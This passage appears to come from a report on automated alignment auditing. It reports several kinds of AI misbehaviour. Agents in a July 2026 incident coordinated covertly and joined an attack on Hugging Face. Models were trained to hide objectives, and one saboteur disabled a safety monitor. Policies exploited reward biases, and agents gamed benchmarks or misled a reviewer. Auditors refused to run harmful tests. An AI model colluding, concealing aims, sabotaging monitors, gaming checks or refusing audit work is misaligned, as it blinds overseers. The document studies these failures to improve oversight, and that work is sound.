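Random review may still give an auditor too little incentive to check answers. In the earlier example, 2% of answers are bad, the auditor earns a reward of 1 for each catch, and each check reduces its net reward by 0.1. If a check always reveals any error and the judge reviews 5% of unflagged answers, the auditor gains from checking only when the penalty for an exposed miss is more than 80 times the reward for a catch.

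Planting known errors works better in this example. If one answer in ten contains a planted error, 11.8% of answers are bad, so the auditor again has an incentive to check each one. Agarwal and colleagues cite a similar idea in Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), where deliberate violations keep a human monitor honest. The planted errors must look like real ones, or the auditor may learn to look only for planted ones.

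### Coordination that nobody requested

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that pricing agents built on language models have settled on prices above the competitive level in simulated markets. It warns that agents can coordinate in this way without being told to and, when the coordination is tacit, without any communication that a monitor could detect.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated openly, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

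Many of these agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they shared the aim of getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. METR, which evaluates AI systems, attributes their participation partly to a general inclination to help their "peers".

This shows that current agents can organise on a large scale against their instructions. The agents were not checking one another, however, so their behaviour does not show that auditors would collude with what they audit. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of the behaviour.

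The investigation itself offers more direct evidence about AI auditors, because METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyze records that were too long for people to read. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and they often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One described a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first had made the act sound too worrying. METR found no sign that either analyst had lied, but could not rule out deception in the analysis as a whole. An auditor that sympathizes with the system it reviews could hide a flaw as effectively as one that had agreed to collude.

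### Would differently built agents betray one another?

A common reply is that collusion among differently built agents would be hard to sustain. Agents with different training may have different goals and misread one another's signals, and any of them could gain by reporting the others. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* cites an essay on the subject, Eric Drexler's *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion*.

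Game theory gives this reply some support. Suppose two auditors each gain 3 per round by staying silent about the other's poor work. Reporting the other earns 5 once, after which both work honestly for 2 per round. If d is the probability that they meet again after each round, silence pays when

3 / (1 − d) > 5 + 2d / (1 − d),

which means d > 2/3, or an average of more than three rounds together. If the reward for reporting rises from 5 to 9, silence pays only when they expect more than seven rounds. Rotating auditors and rewarding reports should therefore both help.

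The July incident is a poor test of diversity, since about 95% of the agents in the attack ran one model and the rest ran another from the same developer. But it challenges the assumption that agents will betray one another for their own gain, because some gave up their own chances to help the group. Betrayal was also rare. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the channel quickly joined the attack. A comment on the LessWrong forum's page for the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part, but its refusal did not stop the others.

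Mixing model families doesn't help if the auditors have stopped looking for errors. Five unrelated models will all learn to stay silent if each is rewarded more for silence than for reporting errors. A developer has good reason to mix model families, but would still need to plant errors and review verdicts that report none.

### What the shared record makes visible

According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, collusion is easier when a small group interacts repeatedly and its members can observe one another. The Alignment Flywheel's team meets all three conditions, because its five roles work in rounds and read the same record. That record helps a red-team agent avoid repeating failed attacks, but it also shows a refinement agent which verifiers pass weak patches.

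The July agents show that a common store can add a lot to what agents achieve. METR judged that they reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time, but METR was unsure how much of the coordination helped.

A developer can keep the full record visible to people but restrict what the agents see. Software could withhold each verdict until the others are in, assign verifiers at random, and hide their identities from the agents whose work they check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that agents should not know what triggers an intervention, and recommends testing them together in simulation to reveal collective failures.

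Each restriction makes the audit somewhat less efficient. If a verdict stays hidden for a week, other agents may spend that week attacking the same case, and an auditor with a cleared memory has to relearn what its predecessor knew. Restrictions can also fail. OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no contact at all, so a developer should test whether its auditors are separate before counting their verdicts as independent.

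## Tests of whether automated auditors catch misalignment

When an auditor reports no flaws, the model may have none, or the auditor may have missed them. Researchers use auditing games to tell these cases apart. One group trains a known flaw into a model, and an auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is investigates the model. The group can then count how often the auditor identifies the flaw.

Most of these games test for misalignment in a policy, meaning that the policy tends to act against its developers' wishes. A flawed reward model can cause this, but researchers usually plant the misalignment by other means, so the results apply only indirectly to teams that audit reward models.

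### From human auditors to agents

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) set the design that later tests followed. The researchers trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that aim, then had four human teams audit it. Three of the teams discovered the aim.

A human team can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Expert auditors are also scarce and vary in skill. Researchers can restart an agent from the same state repeatedly, with and without a tool, and compare its average success to measure how much the tool helps.

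### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models that have 14 hidden behaviours between them. For example, one model flatters every user, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Two of the behaviours are close to reward hacking. One is hardcoding the expected test results for impossible programming problems and presenting the code as a complete solution. The other is leaving loopholes in reward functions that would let an AI system raise its own reward directly.

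All the main target models start from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models described their hidden behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to reveal it. An automated red team drew out confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to remove the confessions. The milder form of this training used only the rewritten answers, while the stronger form, KTO, also trained the models away from the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two forms of concealment training gave 56 models.

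The investigator is an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can chat with the target and, in most configurations, use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it names ten possible behaviours, and it succeeds if a grading model marks any of them as correct. This standard is generous because wrong guesses are not penalised. Every target has a planted behaviour, so the success rate does not measure how often the agent would report a problem in a model that has none.

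### Success by tool and by training method

Three of the tools change how the agent samples from the target. Prefilling makes the target begin its answer with chosen words. User sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion drops the chat format and has it continue raw text. The agent could use these tools one input at a time, or in a "scaffolded" version in which another model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and returns all the results together. Each success rate below comes from 896 runs, 16 for each target.

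| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversation summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Petri is an automated red-teaming agent that expands short scenarios into long conversations. Steering adds a chosen direction to the target's activations while the target writes. Tools that read the activations helped with some targets, but none matched the best scaffolded tools.

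The target model's training affected the success rate as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, but in 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stronger kind. On that harder group, nine of the twelve tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

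The best tool, scaffolded text completion, shows the same divide. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two document-trained groups, but its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the conversation-trained models. The tool makes the target continue raw text, and a model trained on documents about its own behaviour may well reproduce those documents.

Repeating the audit with the same agent would help less than the averages suggest, because it would mostly rediscover the easy behaviours. Five runs would find each behaviour 89% of the time if every behaviour had a 35.5% chance of discovery in each run, but the chances vary widely. The agent with chat alone found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, while in one group of targets it found hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16.

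A different tool can help with such a blind spot. Scaffolded prefilling raised the number of runs in which the agent found the AI regulation behaviour from 1 to 15 out of 16. In most runs, the chat-only agent also failed to find that the target gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. With scaffolded user sampling, the targets wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the targets with milder concealment training.

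### Why good tools did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also measured how often a tool's output contained useful evidence, regardless of what the agent did with it. Some tools that did well on this measure did not improve the agent's success rate, and the researchers give three reasons.

The agent often left a tool unused or used it badly. In two thirds of the runs where it had plain text completion, it never used it. When it prefilled the target's response, it often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding improved the results largely by taking these choices away from the agent.

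Tools could also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the chat-only agent did, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped the agent find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But its success on animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37. Steering towards honesty did more damage, because steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour and the agent pursued those leads.

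Good evidence didn't help when the agent failed to see what it meant. For a model that hardcodes test results, one tool reported internal features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for hardcoding. Petri's summaries of another model clearly described enthusiasm that grew during the conversation, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

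A red-team agent in the Alignment Flywheel could fail in the same ways. A shared record full of earlier findings might distract it, much as Petri's summaries did. An audit team should therefore judge a tool by the flaws its agents find with it, because the quality of its output is a poor guide.

### Anthropic's three auditing agents

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes three agents with different jobs. One of them, the investigator, played the same game as the four human teams and found the hidden aim in 13% of its runs. It tended to stick to its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

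That is a modest result for so many runs. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would succeed at least once 43% of the time. Either the investigators tended to miss the same things, or the outer agent could not always recognise a correct finding. The researchers had also developed the investigator on this game, so its success rate may be lower on an unfamiliar target.

The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and the failures mostly involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations, looking for anything worrying, and it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. However, a person has to review the many suspicious transcripts it produces.

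An auditing team for reward models needs agents for both broad search, which resembles a red team's work, and testing for a named behaviour, which resembles verification. The results suggest that verification is easier to automate, but the two agents faced different tests, so 88% and 70% are not directly comparable.

### Evidence lost in the summary

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including three they had trained to sabotage the company's work. In one conversation, a user asked a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns, which stopped the crashes but left the monitor unable to detect anything.

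Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting scenarios, along with scores and a summary report. A researcher then had two hours to classify the models and got all five right. On its own, the automated audit would have exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The reports on the other two did not flag sabotage, and those models' average scores were no worse than those of the harmless models.

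The agent had almost always scored and summarised the incriminating conversations correctly, but they no longer stood out once it combined them with thousands of others. If 20 conversations out of 2,000 score 9 for sabotage instead of the usual 2, the average rises by only 0.07. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

The harmless variants behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to spot. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated audit would have caught the saboteurs if it had compared them with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5. The test was otherwise easy, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to evade an audit. In practice, an audit team's triage should pass on the worst individual cases along with any averages.

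### A model that exploits reward model biases and hides it

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the model from the original human game so that others could study it. The new version is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, trained in three stages.

In the first stage, the model read synthetic documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to a fictional Oxford study, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, numbers with needless decimal places, and answers that recommend films, and they penalise advice to see a doctor.

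The second stage taught the model to act on this knowledge. The researchers sampled six answers to each prompt, four of them with instructions to exploit the biases secretly. A language model classifier, rather than a real reward model, set the reward for each answer by counting the biases it exploited that were relevant to the conversation. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train the model to favour the two highest-scoring answers over the two lowest.

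The researchers left five biases out of this stage, but the model began to exploit those more often too, so it had learned something broader than a list of habits. The evidence that it had a general aim of pleasing reward models is weaker, because it had still read about those five biases in the first stage. In a harder test, the researchers described a new bias in the prompt. The model followed it only slightly more often when the text attributed it to reward models than when it attributed it to someone else, such as a mathematician, and the difference was within the margin of error. An earlier version built on Claude Haiku had shown a clear increase of 11 percentage points over its training.

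In the third stage, the model learned to hide its aim. An automated red team tried to make it confess, and training favoured the answers that concealed the aim.

### What conversation missed

The researchers then tried to expose the aim using only the model's outputs. They ran 100 red-team conversations with the model after each stage. Before the third stage, the model often explained that it was exploiting biases in reward models. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the red team knew the secret or could dictate the opening words of an answer.

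They also tried two techniques that the concealment training had not covered: user sampling, and having the model complete a passage that described an assistant's strange habits and broke off just before explaining their cause. In the original study, these techniques revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples respectively. Here both rates fell to near zero, so the concealment had spread beyond the forms of questioning used in training.

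In one conversation that shows the change, a user asks why the assistant gave a probability as both a percentage and odds. Before the third stage, the model replies that the habit comes from a bias in reward models. Afterwards, it says the format is "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful".

The model exploited the biases about as often after the third stage as before it, so an auditor could still notice the odd decimals and the film recommendations, although the explanation for them was hidden. The failed techniques were used to look for a mention of reward models, so their near-zero rates do not mean that an auditor would see nothing unusual.

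A policy's visible habits may be enough to start auditing the reward model, because each suggests a possible flaw that an agent can test on counterfactual pairs. Someone auditing the policy has more need to know what explains those habits, because a policy that looks for reward model biases in general may exploit one that nobody has thought to test.

### What an internal feature showed

Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the model's internal features, using a sparse autoencoder that another company, Goodfire, had trained on ordinary Llama. They added up how strongly each feature responded at the start of the assistant's turn across all the second-stage prompts, then looked at the 20 features with the highest totals.

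Feature 30277 became active on the exact words where the model exploited a bias. It responded to needless decimals, film recommendations, encouragement to vote, and populations in brackets after country names. These habits have nothing obvious in common, so the shared feature suggests a common mechanism. The feature was also active on the synthetic documents, which connects the habits to what the model had read about reward models.

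The conversations no longer supplied this kind of evidence. It could help an audit team group scattered oddities under one cause, or find further exploits by searching for other places where the feature is active.

But the researchers already knew the answer when they examined the features. In the original Llama, feature 30277 responds mostly to technical text, including chemistry terms and material about machine learning. An auditor who didn't know what to look for might have dismissed it. The researchers did not run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team. AuditBench gives reason to doubt it, because its agent had features from the same company's autoencoders and gained little from them overall. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, by contrast, interpretability tools were among the most important for finding the hidden aim.

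### Biases planted in a judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the flaw in the reward itself. In their test environment, CHERRL, one LLM judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second checks whether the answer has a chosen feature. The policy trains on

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not).

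The researchers can see both the rubric score and the bonus, so they know when the policy starts to exploit the bonus. The average gap between the reward and the rubric score is half the share of answers with the feature, so a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of the answers have it. The researchers date the onset of reward hacking to the first training step at which the gap and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers both pass set thresholds. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common result.

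A small policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions. The four planted biases favoured particular words, blessings, self-praise, and a rigid format. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the favoured feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover that it increased its reward.

The bonus substantially harmed the policy's performance. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the policy scored 42.8 before training. Training raised the score to 47.4 without a planted bias but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. A general test that used an LLM judge showed much less harm, and none for some biases.

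The runs also suggest that a policy finds a bias earlier when the feature it rewards is more common in good answers. On the instruction tasks, hacking began at step 116 for the favoured words, which were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, and at step 478 for self-praise, which was more common in bad answers. Hacking began in the same order on the health tasks. If this holds more widely, an audit team should start with features that often accompany good answers, although these are also the hardest to recognise as flaws.

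Most of the exploits spread quickly once discovered. The exception was the rigid format, which Qwen3-4B could produce in only 66% of attempts even when asked for it directly. A more capable policy would probably have exploited that bias faster.

### An agent that looks for the onset of hacking

Wang and colleagues then gave the training logs to a detection agent. The logs contain the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards for each training step, but not the two parts that make up each total. The agent compares early answers with late ones and guesses what the policy has learned to exploit. It then writes code to count that feature and narrows down the training step at which the feature took hold. If no guess passes the checks, the agent raises no alarm.

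The researchers compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with monitors that judge the policy's written reasoning one step at a time. The table shows the total distance between each detector's estimates and the true onsets.

| Detector | Total error (training steps) | Runs missed, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 0 |
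| Claude Code, best of four models | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code, worst of four models | 420 | 0 |
| Reasoning monitor | 217 over three runs | 3 |
| Reasoning monitor that also sees the reward | 300 over three runs | 3 |

The reasoning monitors missed all three health runs. A single answer that contains a blessing looks harmless, and the problem is visible only in comparison with earlier answers. The detection agent's biggest error, 82 of its 120 steps, came from the run with the rigid format. The exploit grew slowly in that run, and its onset could be anywhere between steps 301 and 443, depending on the threshold.

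The ranking of the agents is less certain, because one bad estimate can determine it. For the worst Claude Code result, 302 of the 420 steps came from a single run. The comparison also includes only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate. Comparing early answers with late ones works best on a finished log, when the policy has already learned the exploit. A developer who wanted to stop training at the onset would need to test the agent on partial logs.

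Of these tests, CHERRL is the closest to the work of a blue team in the Flywheel, which would have to notice from the policy's behaviour that something in the reward has gone wrong. CHERRL's agent does not propose a repair, however.

### Tests that an auditor refuses to run

Song and Qi (2026) argue in *ANCHOR* that auditing models may also refuse to act out the most harmful scenarios, which makes the system under test look safer than it is.

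The effect of refusals depends on how the team counts them. Suppose an auditor has 100 scenarios, refuses 20 of them, and finds 8 failures in the other 80. If the team records a refusal as "no failure found", the failure rate is 8%. If half of the refused scenarios would also have exposed a failure, the true rate is 18%. Refusals are likely to cluster in the most dangerous areas, so the team would likely miss the most failures there. In the Flywheel, a refused test should leave audit coverage uncertainty high for that class of case, and the case should go to another auditor or a person.

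### Is the flaw in the reward model or the policy?

Faults in a policy and faults in its reward model can occur separately. An auditor who notices that a policy keeps recommending films doesn't yet know whether the reward model favours film recommendations, because the habit could have come from documents the policy read.

| | Reward favours the feature | Reward does not favour it |
|---|---|---|
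| Policy shows the feature | CHERRL's six hacked runs | AuditBench's planted behaviours |
| Policy does not show it | CHERRL's other two runs | Nothing to repair |

If the reward model favours the feature, the developer needs to repair the reward model and then check whether the policy has kept the habit. If the fault is only in the policy, repairing the reward model will not fix it. An auditor who examines only the policy's behaviour will miss a reward model flaw that no policy has yet exploited, such as the Skywork reward model's preference for triple spaces.

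None of the auditing games measures how well a team of agents finds flaws in a reward model by examining it directly. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's experiment with planted bonuses measured this for a single search method, but tested only the initial proposals. CHERRL's agent sees the reward's scores but cannot submit new answers for scoring. A fuller test would plant biases in a reward model and have the whole team work on it, from the initial search to a confirmed breach.

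### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planted flaws are useful for comparing auditors, but much less useful for predicting how many natural flaws an audit will find. If one tool finds twice as many planted flaws as another on the same targets, that is a good reason to prefer it for similar targets.

Tests that use planted flaws may be too easy. AuditBench cites evidence that the narrow training used to plant a flaw changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity. Misalignment that develops gradually over a long training run may leave no such trace. Planted flaws also come from people's ideas of what can go wrong, so an auditor trained on similar ideas has an advantage.

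Tests that use models with planted flaws may be harder than real audits in one way, because researchers trained many of these models to deny what they were doing. A reward model does not deny its flaws, and a policy that has learned to pad its answers may not try to hide it. In AuditBench, the average success rate on the easiest group of targets was more than twice the rate on the hardest, and nobody knows which group natural flaws resemble more.

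These audits do find flaws that nobody planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found unplanned behaviours in Claude 4, but nobody knows what share of the total it found. In AuditBench, a language model scanned 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for behaviours that the researchers had not planted. It found that some targets continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's reply. The researchers traced this to an error in the data for the stronger concealment training, then retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. The fault appeared in a fifth of the transcripts, so it was hard to miss.

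## Deciding how much to delegate and when an audit is finished

Nobody knows what share of natural flaws an automated audit finds, so a developer has to decide which of the agents' verdicts to accept without review and when to stop searching.

### Three levels of human involvement

Malomgré and Simoens describe three levels of human involvement in the Alignment Flywheel and match them to the risk of the setting.

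| Risk | What agents do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Confirm flaws and make repairs | How to handle anomalies that the agents or periodic reports bring up |
| Medium | Group flaws and propose batches of patches | Whether to release each batch, based on a summary |
| High | Search for flaws and draft patches | Whether to accept or change the patch for each high-impact case, and whether to sign each batch |

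Suppose a hospital's agents confirm 400 breaches in a month, including 60 with a high impact, and package the repairs into four batches. If a case takes ten minutes to review and a batch summary takes thirty, people spend 12 hours at the high level, where they review the 60 high-impact cases and the four summaries, and two hours at the medium level, where they review only the summaries. The medium level saves ten hours by skipping the original cases, but reading those cases is how a person could notice that the agents had misjudged one. A reviewer at the medium level should at least see the worst cases, because summaries can hide them, as Treutlein and colleagues found.

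Malomgré and Simoens base the level of human involvement on the domain's risk, regulation and the organisation's policy, not on how well the agents have performed. They leave the cost of human review to further work. But one hospital assistant may both confirm appointments and discuss warfarin, which carry different risks. It would make more sense to set the level separately for each class of case, and to reduce human involvement only after the agents have passed tests on that class.

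### What laboratories delegated in 2026

AI companies' published accounts mostly concern audits of policies, not reward models. Anthropic's main example is its automated behavioural audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, the company runs 2,300 sessions for each model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model plays the user and simulates tool results, and a separate judge model scores the target on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also lists autonomous follow-up investigations.

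Anthropic uses the audit to compare models. In July, it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this measure. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Opus 5.

The audit is one of several checks. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 presents it alongside reports from pilot use, a review of the training data, and automated monitoring of the model's use inside Anthropic. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers reviews of proposed code changes and a review before the company starts using a model internally.

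Both documents include Claude's own review of the assessment, which is a weak check if Claude shares the errors of the models that did the auditing. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the LessWrong forum, also notes that most of the evaluators come from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique claims only that some of the conclusions are too confident, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

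eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI was also expanding a system in which automated investigators monitor models' reasoning and use of tools in real time.

The companies still make the final risk judgment, and outsiders can dispute it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. It also finds no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development caused by AI, and cites external testing in support. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the pace of development for its next model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objected that METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, from closely related models. The commentator tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk was low, but complained that such assessments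 come down to "vibes" once the data are in.

A company can also limit delegation by setting a waiting period. An ninh Thủ đô's *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a commitment in November to wait at least two weeks after training a model before using it to help train the next one.

### Failures that benchmarks can measure

Delegation is easier to justify when people can settle how to measure success before the agents start. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking.

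Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read earlier results, wrote a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate evaluator then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

and combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n values and takes the nth root. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 1% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of only 20%, so an agent gains little by neglecting one benchmark. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

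The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from the agents. The agents' top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on this benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and reduced the targeted behaviour in almost all of the Petri audits. Using several benchmarks mattered, because agents that optimised only one did not produce a method that generalised.

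For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. But starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. People contributed most by choosing the failures, the benchmarks and the rules.

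Some agents broke those rules, with confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In 10, it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer of its plan. Some attempts involved more than one of these. None became a reported method. The true rate may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agents, approved their code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so it could have missed the same tricks in each role.

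In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on a Petri alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 had been optimising the model's Petri score, so this is weaker evidence than an improvement on a hidden benchmark would be.

### Judgments that no benchmark can settle

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that agents could badly mislead people on work that has no such measure. They are concerned with the decision to deploy a very capable AI system, and they assume that none of the research agents is secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

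The argument starts from the overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers cannot measure this directly without putting the system where it could do serious harm. They instead use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how strong the results are as evidence about hidden objectives. No clear criterion exists for such judgments, and people get them wrong in systematic ways. If people train agents on human approval and then review the agents' work, the errors that remain will be the ones people tend to miss. In most sciences, later results expose such errors, but here the first sign of one could be a catastrophe.

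People make these errors too, so the argument also needs a reason to expect agents' errors to be harder to spot. Bowkis and colleagues give five:

- Training favours work that looks right to reviewers.
- Agents make unfamiliar mistakes, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what the test is for.
- Agents with similar training make similar errors.
- Agents can produce more research than people have time to read carefully.
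- Some future arguments may be beyond human understanding.

An assessment can also fail when every individual result is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a reward model has a serious flaw. It passes ten tests, each twice as likely to give a pass if there is no flaw. If the tests are independent, the odds of a flaw fall from 0.25 to 0.25 / 2¹⁰, a probability of about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests depend on the same mistaken assumption, which would make a flawed model pass as easily as a sound one. The odds become

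0.25 × (0.9 / 2¹⁰ + 0.1) = 0.025,

a probability of about 2.5%. The results are the same, but the risk is a hundred times higher.

There is still little evidence that agents' errors will be harder to spot. Bowkis and colleagues predict that they will be, mainly because of how training works. They cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples, but they concede that many such errors are relatively easy to catch today.

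Chen and colleagues accept that automated research can be dangerous when flawed human judgment decides whether it succeeded. The best reply is to delegate tasks whose success can be measured with benchmarks instead, and they chose failures of this kind. This answers the worry for those tasks, but people still have to judge whether the benchmarks measure the right thing. Chen and colleagues also say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

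Many of an audit team's mistakes are reversible, which offers another partial answer. A hospital can withdraw a bad reward model patch after nurses complain and learn from the error, a chance the developer of a catastrophically misaligned system would not have. Reversibility is less reassuring during training, because a policy may keep what it learned from a bad patch even after the patch is withdrawn.

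An agent can safely handle some audit tasks, such as deciding whether code passes a hidden test that someone else wrote. Other tasks require judgment, such as deciding whether an answer is flattering, whether the coverage map has the right categories, or whether ten clean results show that the reward model is sound.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for such judgments, and both have unsolved problems. One is to train on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, but nobody can check this without being able to judge the harder task. The other is to break the judgment into smaller questions, for example through a debate between two agents. Some of these questions will still be hard to judge, and existing methods don't provide a way to combine answers whose errors are related. They suggest studying these problems on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't.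 A hospital could have pharmacists settle a set of cases and then test whether non-specialists reach the same verdicts with agents' help.

### How often people miss silent defects

Sending a case to a person helps only if the person notices what is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the tests provided. The instructions warned that those tests covered only basic functions.

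Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. The table shows how far they got in their checks.

| Stage reached | Silent defects, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
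| A check aimed at a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two by less targeted means. Most failures came from checking the wrong thing. In one task, the program was supposed to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the defect, and testing a cancelled charge would not have revealed it either. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

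Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than others. After seeing their first-round results, participants raised their success rate from 28% to 51%, though their confidence was no better calibrated.

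A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The tasks were also much smaller than real software projects, and the success rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that confident reviewers can miss a lot, but they don't establish a miss rate that a hospital could adopt.

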